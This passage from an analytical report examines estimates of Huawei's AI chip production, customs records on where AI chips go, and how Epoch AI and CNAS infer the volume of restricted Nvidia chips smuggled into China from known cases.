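Part of the spread comes from the product mix, since a 910C uses two dies and a 910B uses one. Asia Business Daily's *Huawei to Double Advanced AI Chip Production Next Year* reports that Bloomberg's sources also gave a figure of up to 1 million dies for 2025. The 300,000 910Cs would take 600,000 of those. If the other 400,000 all became 910Bs, the total would be 700,000 chips, the same as Bernstein's. Bloomberg's lower number may therefore be consistent with Bernstein's. The SemiAnalysis mix does conflict with Bloomberg's figure, because it needs nearly 1.5 million dies.

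The Commerce Department's figure covers only Huawei, but it is unclear whether it includes chips with TSMC dies. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, gave the figure at a House hearing in June 2025. A congressman asked whether an earlier statement of 200,000 referred to Huawei or to all Chinese AI chips. Kessler replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*.

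Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have meant only chips made entirely within China. Taken literally, that would make even 200,000 too high, because hardly any Chinese HBM was available in 2025. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, made the same point about the chip's origins (*Moolenaar*, 2025). Kessler's number makes more sense as a count of chips with SMIC dies, whatever their memory. That reading also fits the word "capacity", which would naturally mean what Chinese factories could make that year, excluding anything Huawei assembled from older stock.

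But scope can't explain the whole gap. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, far more than Kessler's number under any reading. By contrast, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 is less powerful than the 910C and suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the earlier chips. Low yields could also explain the weaker chip, even if SMIC made more of the earlier chips. In the yield example above, a wafer of 950s provides about twice the computing power of a wafer of 910Cs.

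McGuire also credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, but SemiAnalysis had published a figure of 805,000 three months earlier. He may have used its forecast for 2026, which was 250,000 to 300,000. His summary makes SemiAnalysis appear to roughly agree with the Commerce Department.

Epoch AI sided with SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis has more expertise in semiconductors and gave a far more detailed analysis than the other sources, whose estimates had appeared only as numbers in the press. These are reasonable grounds, but they aren't independent evidence that its estimate is right.

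Revenue provides a rough check. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's AI chip revenue for 2025 at $7.5 billion. If Huawei sold 200,000 chips, that would be $37,500 each, more than Nvidia was getting for an H100. If it sold 800,000, that would be about $9,400 each, only a little more than Cambricon charged for a chip with a third of the 910C's power. The first price looks too high and the second rather low, so the true number of chips may lie in between. The second price could also be low because Huawei kept some of the chips for its own cloud and booked no sale for them.

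Huawei's own statements aren't detailed enough to establish how many chips were produced. In September 2026 it said it had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that link many Ascend chips together. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) describes them as 910C systems. Huawei's best-known 910C system holds 384 chips, so 1,000 of those would hold 384,000. But The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* notes that Huawei didn't give the number of chips in each system, and some of the systems probably shipped in 2026.

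### Estimates for 2026 to 2028

Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap estimates that the company will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100e. The study calculates Huawei's total from the memory available for each chip. The last column here shows each row converted at the study's rates.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e, roughly |
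|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Half of the chips in this estimate are 950PRs, and the figure for those is Huawei's reported production target rather than a count of parts. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report of 1.5 million. But the Journal reported what Huawei expected to ship, so both totals may be based partly on the company's own plans.

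In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that put Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s. At about 2.5 H100e each, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100e, less than half of Epoch AI's figure.

Neither estimate can be checked against a final count yet, but both can be compared with what analysts expected a year earlier. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. They expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks enough was left for another 280,000 chips. A limit based on parts also stops applying when the design no longer uses those parts, as with Huawei's 950PR, which doesn't need HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered that option but judged it unsuitable for leading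 models.

Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported a forecast from Bloomberg's sources of 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million Ascend dies of all types in 2026. Epoch AI now expects fewer 910Cs but more dies in total, with about 3 million in 1.5 million chips.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI forecast similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM, but Epoch AI's forecast requires only about half as much Chinese memory. SemiAnalysis forecast 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which use eight stacks each, while Epoch AI forecasts 240,000 950DTs, which use four.

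Even that may be too optimistic. According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was getting yields of 20% to 30% on its most advanced HBM in October 2026, compared with about 70% at South Korea's SK Hynix. A 30% yield would give CXMT 50% more usable HBM than a 20% yield. In late November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei didn't say who supplied its HBM. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall by about 14%.

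CXMT's HBM production matters far more for later years, when the foreign stockpile is gone. Using SemiAnalysis figures, Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise this production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The 2028 figure is a fifth of CXMT's projected capacity, which implies a total of 500,000 wafers a month. Morgan Stanley projects the same total for 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT's total capacity to be slightly below 500,000 in 2030.

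With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Timing has a large effect on the estimates for earlier years. Epoch AI treats the wafer figures as year-end rates and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip, which together cut its 2026 figure for Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

### From Ascends to H100-equivalents

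Even an exact count of Ascend chips would leave their computing power uncertain. A total of 400,000 910Bs could equal 113,000 to 162,000 H100e, depending on which published speed is right. The 910C's published 16-bit speeds vary much less, from 780 to 800 trillion operations per second, but there is no published 8-bit speed. Epoch AI assumes it is twice the 16-bit speed, which makes a 910C equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100.

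On this basis, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's chip mix would give only about 390,000 H100e because it includes fewer 910Cs. Epoch AI's interval is also based only on the chips' rated performance. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, Epoch AI's chip counts would give about 430,000 H100e, just below the bottom of its interval.

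Both versions of the Ascend 950 count as half an H100 based on arithmetic speed, even though the 950DT reads its memory 2.5 times as fast as the 950PR. Measured by memory speed instead, the 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM would equal about 290,000 H100s rather than 120,000.

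## What do customs records reveal about where chips went?

Estimates based on sales or parts give the number of chips but not the countries they went to. Customs records can help identify those countries, because most AI chips have to cross a border. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, as 何 notes in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026), and most of the buyers are elsewhere. A chip that leaves Taiwan should therefore appear in both Taiwan's export records and another country's import records, but recognising it in those records is difficult.

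### Product codes

Customs offices classify goods by the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes that countries can extend with more digits. An AI chip can fall under at least four of these codes, depending on what it is mounted in.

| Code | AI goods it covers | Other goods it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | complete AI servers | ordinary servers and other processing units |
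| 8471.80 | some accelerator units | other add-on units for computers |
| 8473.30 | accelerator cards and boards | computer parts of all kinds |
| 8542.31 | loose AI chips | processors for phones, cars and appliances |

None of these codes depends on a chip's speed. When the United States put a 25% tariff on the most advanced AI chips in January 2026, it listed the first three codes but also had to set performance thresholds, according to Consilium Law.

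American importers have a ten-digit code for graphics processors (GPUs), which include Nvidia's accelerators. But the Federal Reserve (2026) found that imports under this code were far below what TSMC's production for Nvidia would imply, probably because most GPUs arrive inside cards or servers. The same problem affects chips in general. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States needs net imports of about 15% of the world's chips. In 2023 it reported only $40 billion of chip imports, about 5% of the roughly $800 billion in world exports.

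A broad customs code overcounts AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips and finds $304 billion of world imports in 2023, about three times Nvidia's compute revenue for the following year.

Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US customs codes and found that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025. His category includes everything used to build and run AI infrastructure, so it is much wider than chips. Sorting the codes more accurately also can't separate two products that share one.

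Countries may also classify the same machine differently, so analysts often add several codes together before comparing records. The Federal Reserve did this for trade between the United States and Taiwan, which totaled roughly $13 billion in July 2025 under the first three codes.

Once an analyst has a value for the trade, the conversion to chips is simple:

chips = trade value × AI servers' share of the value × chips per server ÷ price per server

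Customs records supply only the first of these numbers.

### The AI Chip Imports explorer

In October 2026, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI introduced the AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database of where chips have gone since 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says it combines customs data from around the world with data on domestic production. Taiwan has a near-monopoly on packaging, so analysts can start there and follow the chips outwards. The production data cover chips that may never cross a border, such as Huawei's.

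Any estimate of this kind also has to subtract re-exports:

chips that stay in a country = domestic production + imports − exports

Adding up countries' imports would count many chips twice, once in Mexico and again in the United States. S&P Global (2026) reports that Mexican imports of servers from Taiwan had reached $28.4 billion. Mexico in turn supplied 34.5% of US server imports in the first half of 2026, nearly as much as Taiwan's 36%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Hong Kong also leads to double counting, because United Nations data treat it as separate from China.

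Epoch AI's shares of 72% for the United States and 10% for China come from the explorer. The American share has been rising. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, the explorer's figures are 60–63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The overall share is close to the recent ones because so much of the capacity is recent. By Epoch AI's totals, more than a third of it dates from the first half of 2026.

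China received 18% of the chips by number but 10% of the capacity, so the average chip there was about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

A chip that leaves a country without an export record stays in that country's total unless the analyst corrects for it. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about 2% of the world's capacity in mid-2026. If the customs data missed all of these chips, China's share would be about 12% instead of 10%. At the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million H100e, it would be about 15%. The American share would hardly change if most of the chips had been credited to countries such as Malaysia.

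### The Malaysian gap

Two countries record the same trade, so an analyst can compare their figures. These paired figures are called mirror statistics. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published in September 2026, compared China's server imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's server exports to China for 2024 and 2025:

gap = $3.8 billion recorded by China − $0.6 billion recorded by Malaysia = $3.2 billion

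Recent cases give a range of prices for converting customs values into chip counts. Malaysian customs seized 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026) and another 30 worth $12.2 million in October (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* cites a US indictment involving 27 servers worth about $7.6 million, and an allegation that 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion went to China. An AI server typically holds eight accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware.

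| Source of the price | Price per server | Price per chip | Chips in $3.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June seizure | $181,000 | $23,000 | 142,000 |
| Alleged diversion of 240,000 chips | not given | $31,000 | 102,000 |
| US indictment | $281,000 | $35,000 | 91,000 |
| October seizure | $407,000 | $51,000 | 63,000 |

The range of 63,000 to 142,000 chips assumes that the whole gap consists of AI servers. If ordinary servers made up half the value, the number of AI chips would halve. The two seizures happened after the period in question, and the number of chips in each seized server is a guess.

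A higher price per chip doesn't necessarily mean less computing power. If the 63,000 chips at $51,000 each were Blackwells, they would have the computing power of about 157,000 H100s, which is more than the 142,000 H100s at the lower price. Both figures are well below Epoch AI's median for all smuggling. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, believe more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including the rest of the server and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s, also far more than either figure.

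Malaysia imported enough hardware to supply such a trade. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* puts Malaysia's imports from Taiwan at $1.12 billion in January 2025 and $2.74 billion in April. Imports in March were about $1.87 billion, so these three months total $5.7 billion, well above the two-year gap.

The headline refers to these goods as GPUs, but according to an earlier Tom's Hardware report, Taiwan's public data give only the broad heading for computers, which also includes cheap laptops. Malaysia was also building large data centres at the time. High imports are therefore consistent with diversion but do not prove it.

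### Could the gap be innocent?

Freight and insurance, which import values usually include and export values usually leave out, can explain only a little of the gap. If Malaysia's $0.6 billion were the whole trade, shipping and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers. Even a generous 10% would add only $60 million.

Rules on origin could explain much more of the gap. United Nations guidelines advise countries to record imports by where the goods were made and exports by their last known destination. Suppose a factory in Penang sells a server to a dealer in Singapore, who resells it to a customer in Shanghai. China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore, so the gap would grow even though nobody had broken a rule.

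The same guidelines also raise a problem for the smuggling explanation. A server built in Taiwan and shipped through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese. A smuggled server would add to the Malaysian gap only if it was assembled in Malaysia or if China's records gave the wrong origin. A breakdown of China's imports by both origin and country of dispatch would help settle this.

To test for trade through hubs, an analyst could check whether Malaysia's server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong account for the missing $3.2 billion. If they did, the analyst would know the route but not whether the trade was legal, since smugglers use the same hubs.

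Smuggling is hard to tell apart from ordinary free-zone trade and honest misclassification because smugglers also use free zones and misdescribe goods. Goods that pass through a free zone may never formally enter Malaysia, so its trade statistics can miss them. A clerk may also record a server as computer parts by mistake. In both of the 2026 seizures, customs officers found the servers in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork described the October shipment as electric components and the June one as computer components.

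If such a shipment got through and the Chinese importer declared it correctly, it would produce this kind of gap. The importer would have less reason to lie than the exporter. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that Chinese authorities often ignore such imports, although they officially discourage purchases of American AI chips.

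Even servers that left Malaysia without a proper record may not have contained restricted chips. Some could have been ordinary servers, and others could have contained H20 chips, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for more than half of the two years.

Several kinds of evidence could narrow this down:

- **Price per machine:** Trade records often list quantities as well as values, as AI Analytics explains for the United States. If China's imports from Malaysia averaged $200,000 or more per machine, few of them could be ordinary servers.
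- **Changes over time:** Malaysia began to require permits for exports of American AI chips on 14 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). If Malaysia's recorded exports then fell while China's recorded imports did not, that would suggest that exporters were avoiding the permits. A more recent test may come from Nvidia's reported instruction to its manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia after the US rule of November 2026.
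- **Serial numbers:** The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian buyer, who had received it as a sample in late 2025.

The serial numbers are much stronger evidence of restricted chips moving from Malaysia to China than the trade gap is. But that one machine would account for only about a thousandth of the $3.2 billion if it cost as much as a GB200 rack. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers, which would let inspectors check many more machines.

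For now, the gap is good evidence that the two countries' records miss or misplace a large trade in servers. It is weaker evidence of smuggling, and Juniewicz uses only the phrase "consistent with" in the title. In February 2025, Malaysia rejected claims that it was a smuggling route (WorldECR, *Malaysia denies chip smuggling claims, reaffirms export control commitments*, 2025). The following month, its government was planning tighter rules after the United States asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported.

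### Records of single shipments and purchases

National totals don't show who traded what, but records of individual shipments can include the sender, the recipient and a description of the goods. Researchers can therefore search them for named chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade data from South-East Asia. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

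The 50 shipments were worth $268,000 on average, about the price of one eight-chip server. At $30,000 a chip, they would contain around 450 chips in total. Much of the value may come from a single day in March 2025, when a Hong Kong company called Profit New Limited traded $8.7 million of chips, according to Tom's Hardware. If the $13.4 million total includes all of that trade, a search that missed that day would have found only about a third of the total.

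These records also need interpretation. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has chip-testing facilities and so a legitimate reason to receive them. C4ADS inferred diversion from the repeated pattern of movements. Some of the more valuable shipments also had no entries for freight, insurance or weight, and their declared values were suspiciously round.

C4ADS also searched Chinese government records for purchases. In records from July 2025 to January 2026, it found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which went through companies without the usual credentials. An earlier C4ADS investigation, covering several years of such records, found $6.48 million of purchases.

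A purchase record shows that someone sold restricted chips inside China, but not when or how they crossed the border. Some of the 56 chips could have come from the 50 shipments, so adding the two findings might count them twice.

Both findings are minimums. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, which excludes any server that a smuggler declared as electric components. The purchase data cover about six months and only public institutions, while the largest buyers of AI chips in China are private companies that don't publish their contracts. The shipment data come from a few countries' records. C4ADS notes that Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than 300 times the value of the 50 shipments. That figure doesn't show how much of the hardware went to China.

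A researcher also can't scale these minimums up to a total without knowing what share of the trade the records capture. The 50 shipments equal about 0.4% of the Malaysian gap, but that isn't a detection rate, because the shipments also went through Vietnam and India and the gap may not all be smuggling. Neither of C4ADS's counts would change if private companies smuggled ten times as many chips under false descriptions.

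## How is the number of smuggled chips inferred from known cases?

Researchers start from the smuggling cases that police, prosecutors and reporters have uncovered, then estimate how many more chips were smuggled undetected.

In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, guessed that smugglers had taken hundreds or low thousands of restricted AI chips into China. It later estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in 2024 alone. Smuggling probably grew quickly, because the United States had tightened its controls in October 2023. But reporters had also started to look for it, so CNAS had far more evidence for its second estimate.

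### Sellers multiplied by volume

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) takes its evidence from six news outlets, court cases and online advertisements. One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. Singapore arrested three people over servers worth $390 million. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

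CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Among listings that mentioned the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for cards. If half the listings were for servers and half for cards, they would total about 106,000 chips, close to the 100,000 that CNAS calculated for December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two sellers may advertise the same chips, and a broker may advertise chips they have not yet found. Stock also differs from annual sales, since a seller could sell out several times a year.

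CNAS's simulation covers two routes, one made up of many small purchases through resellers and the other of a few front companies that buy in bulk. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) borrows CNAS's figures for a simpler calculation:

chips smuggled in a year = number of sellers × chips per seller

For 2024, the 90% interval for the number of sellers is 38 to 150. This fits two newspaper investigations from that summer, which found more than 70 distributors and nearly 100 shops. The 95% interval for each seller's annual volume is much wider, at 204 to 12,000 chips. If both quantities are log-normally distributed (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), their medians are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips per seller, which multiply to about 118,000 chips.

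The range of estimated totals depends on how the simulation draws the sellers' volumes. With exactly 75 sellers, if the simulation draws one volume and applies it to all of them, 90% of the totals fall between about 21,000 and 650,000 chips. If it draws a separate volume for each seller, high and low volumes largely offset each other, and the range narrows to about 155,000 to 260,000. The median total also rises, because a few very large sellers pull up the sum.

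If one uncertain volume is applied to every seller, and the number of sellers is also uncertain, the estimate ranges from about 19,000 to 750,000 chips. CNAS's 90% interval was 17,000 to 772,000, about as wide as it would be if nobody knew what a typical seller handles. Epoch AI considers that too wide and the range from drawing each seller's volume separately too narrow. It uses a compromise in which all sellers share one error and each also has its own.

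### The cases behind Epoch AI's estimate

Every smuggled chip is diverted from the legitimate supply chain to a forbidden destination and then resold inside China. Epoch AI therefore makes one estimate of the total from diversion and another from resale, then combines them.

The diversion estimate starts with a list of 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The list leaves out attempts known to have failed. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes one such case, in which US authorities allege that three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million and later another 500. Neither order went through, so the servers aren't counted in the total.

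Two cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e. The larger, at 141,000, involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of Supermicro, over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Supermicro itself. They allege that most of the servers went to China, but specify only $510 million worth, which reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the servers went there.

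Officials have argued that Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer, a company in Bangkok, didn't have the 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity that the servers needed, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Epoch AI's figure of 80,000 chips is consistent with that power requirement, since 80,000 chips would draw 112 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling. Nvidia replied that a start-up's plans to grow in a friendly country are not a red flag.

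The other large case is the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, though the evidence for it is much weaker. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the 50,000-chip difference as 111,000 H100e because most of those chips seem to be Blackwells. Some of them could have been in transit, in storage or at sites Nvidia had not visited, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 went to China.

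NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and that a criminal investigation followed in 2025. In late November 2026, the government put the company on a trade blacklist. The government cited a significant risk of diversion but presented no evidence that any had occurred, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia chips were diverted to China, reversing denials*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

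The other ten cases range from about 10,000 H100s to a student's six A100s. Two of them, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to the $390 million in the Singapore case that CNAS cited.

### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI discounts each case for the chance that its chips never reached China. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that 80% of what remains is accurate, with a 90% interval of 61% to 94%. Finally it divides by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has become publicly known:

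total smuggled = alleged chips × share that reached China × accuracy ÷ detection rate

Taking the midpoint of Epoch AI's range for each of the two big cases and leaving the small ones whole gives:

Supermicro = 141,000 × 0.75 ≈ 106,000

Megaspeed = 111,000 × 0.5 ≈ 55,000

ten smaller cases ≈ 30,000

after the accuracy discount = 191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000 H100e

The detection rate then has a very large effect.

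| Detection rate | Total from the discounted cases | Total with no discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million H100e | 2.82 million H100e |
| 25% | 612,000 | 1.13 million |
| 60% | 255,000 | 470,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 353,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation has a median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The median is somewhat below the 612,000 in the table, which may be because the report is inconsistent about the detection rate. The main text gives the rate a median of 25% and a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives a median of 24.5% and an interval of 10% to 60%.

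The footnote's numbers are consistent, because a log-normal distribution with an interval of 10% to 60% has a median of 24.5%. An interval of 10% to 80% would have a median of 28%, and it fits the published results better. Combined with the discounted cases above, the wider interval gives about 540,000 H100e (180,000 to 1.6 million), which is very close to what Epoch AI reports, while the footnote's interval gives about 620,000 (230,000 to 1.7 million). The simulation may therefore have used a median detection rate closer to 28%.

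A single case can also change the total substantially. At a 25% detection rate, the total falls to about 430,000 H100e if none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China and rises to about 790,000 if all of them did. If only the $510 million of Supermicro servers that prosecutors specify had reached China, the total would be about 370,000. A trial could therefore change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of H100e, even if the evidence about undetected smuggling stayed the same.

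### Where does the 25% come from?

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch AI took its median from research on other offences, which puts detection at about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It prefers these rates to those for drug smuggling because smuggling chips also involves financial fraud. It also argues that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment, because an investigator who catches a repeat offender once can often find the earlier deals too.

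These are sensible reasons for choosing a rate above the one for drugs, but they give little basis for choosing between 15% and 40%. A rate for fraud may also describe the share of offenders caught, whereas this calculation needs the share of chips detected. Suppose there are four schemes of 100,000 chips and 200 schemes of 1,000 chips. If the authorities find two of the large schemes and ten of the small ones, they have detected 6% of the schemes but 35% of the chips. Large schemes are probably easier to find because they involve more people and paperwork, so the rate for chips would probably be higher than one based on offenders.

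Delays in bringing charges, however, can make known cases understate smuggling. The lawyer David Rybicki told Gerut that most export investigations take years to develop, so cases now under investigation may not lead to charges for several years. The US Attorney General, Todd Blanche, put the number of investigations into possible export crimes at "dozens, if not hundreds", according to Minval Politika's *Генпрокурор США вступился за Nvidia на фоне расследований*. The New York Times reported in *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose* that the Justice Department has brought only about half a dozen smuggling cases against Nvidia customers.

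Epoch AI's list contains only public cases, so an estimate based on it needs the rate at which smuggling schemes become publicly known. Many schemes from 2025 had had little time to become known by April 2026. If the detection rates for tax evasion and fraud describe offences that had more time to be discovered, they are too high for this estimate.

### What new cases do to the estimate

Several cases have become public since Epoch AI published its model. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over servers containing Blackwell B300 chips. The prosecutors allege that 74 servers reached China, and the coast guard seized another 56 in May, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia said it had found no indication that its employee knew of the alleged scheme. The case is still before the court.

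At eight chips each, the 74 servers would contain 592 chips, or about 1,500 H100e. The New York Times values them at nearly $40 million. The coast guard intercepted 43% of the 130 servers, but that isn't a detection rate, because it comes from a scheme that the authorities found. They came across it during a drug investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*, so another scheme of the same size could easily have escaped notice.

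In October, US authorities arrested a man they accuse of smuggling servers with $300 million of AI chips to China. If the chips had the same average price and mix as those in Epoch AI's Supermicro entry, there would be about 9,600 of them, or 17,000 H100 equivalents.

If Epoch AI added this case and kept its detection rate at 25%, the estimated total would rise by 68,000 H100e, four times the size of the case. But a new case could also mean that investigators detect a larger share of smuggled chips than Epoch AI thought. A total of 530,000 H100e at 25% detection implies about 132,500 known, so adding 17,000 to the known cases without changing the total would raise the detection rate to 28%. An analyst could decide which number to change only with new evidence about how investigators find cases. Chips that moved in 2026 also don't belong in a total for the end of 2025.

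One report in November attributed the alleged diversion of 240,000 chips to a former Megaspeed executive. That is over 100,000 more than the 136,000 chips Megaspeed is known to have imported by November 2025. Some of the others may have arrived later. The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million of equipment that went to Megaspeed after mid-2025, when Nvidia says it blocked sales to the company. But at the same average price, that would be only about 26,000 chips, and some of them are probably already included in the 136,000. Either much of the alleged trade went through other companies or the 240,000 figure is too high.

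### The estimate from the resale side

For its resale estimate, Epoch AI starts from the Chinese market where sellers openly offer restricted chips. Selling them isn't a crime in China, so sellers are easier to find. Epoch AI uses CNAS's ranges for 2024 but widens the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200 for 2025, when fewer reporters tried to count them.

Epoch AI also treats April to July 2025 separately. H20 sales had stopped during those months, and demand for smuggled chips rose. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips were sold in that period, which Epoch AI converts into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e.

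One seller reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. At the same average price, that would be about 9,600 chips in roughly three months, or about 38,000 a year. This rate is just under the top of Epoch AI's range for a seller's volume, which Epoch AI raises to 40,000 chips a year for these months.

Some Chinese companies import chips themselves without using these sellers. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through the resale market, with a 90% interval of 57% to 96%, and scales up its estimate accordingly, which adds 22% at the median. The resale-based estimate is then 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

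Most of the evidence for this estimate is what sellers told reporters. The Wall Street Journal spoke to 25 of the distributors it found, and The New York Times spoke to 11. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate to a possible customer. If chips pass from an importer to a broker to a shop, adding up the three businesses' volumes counts each chip three times. Both problems would make the estimate too high.

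Epoch AI's combined estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100e, an average of 120,000 a quarter. The $1 billion in chips that the Financial Times reported equals only 37% of that quarterly average, even though it comes from a period of unusually high demand. The model therefore implies that the newspaper's investigation missed most of the trade.

### Does combining the two sides make the estimate more certain?

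Epoch AI combines the diversion and resale estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. The result is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of that interval is 5.4 times the bottom, compared with about nine times for diversion alone and ten for resale alone. Averaging narrows the range only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent.

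One way to test this is to treat each side's estimate as a log-normal distribution with its published median and interval. Averaging independent draws from the two distributions, with 60% of the weight on diversion, almost exactly reproduces Epoch AI's result. The same inputs can then be combined in other ways.

| Method | Median H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published result | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
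| Averaged draws, independent errors | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.5 million |
| Averaged draws, fully shared errors | 600,000 | 200,000 to 1.9 million |
| Precision weighting on a log scale | 600,000 | 270,000 to 1.3 million |
| Mixture of the two distributions | 590,000 | 190,000 to 1.9 million |

Precision weighting is the standard way to combine two measurements of the same thing. It weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance (a measure of spread), and working on a log scale stops very high draws from dominating. It gives the narrowest range, but it too assumes that the errors in the two measurements are independent.

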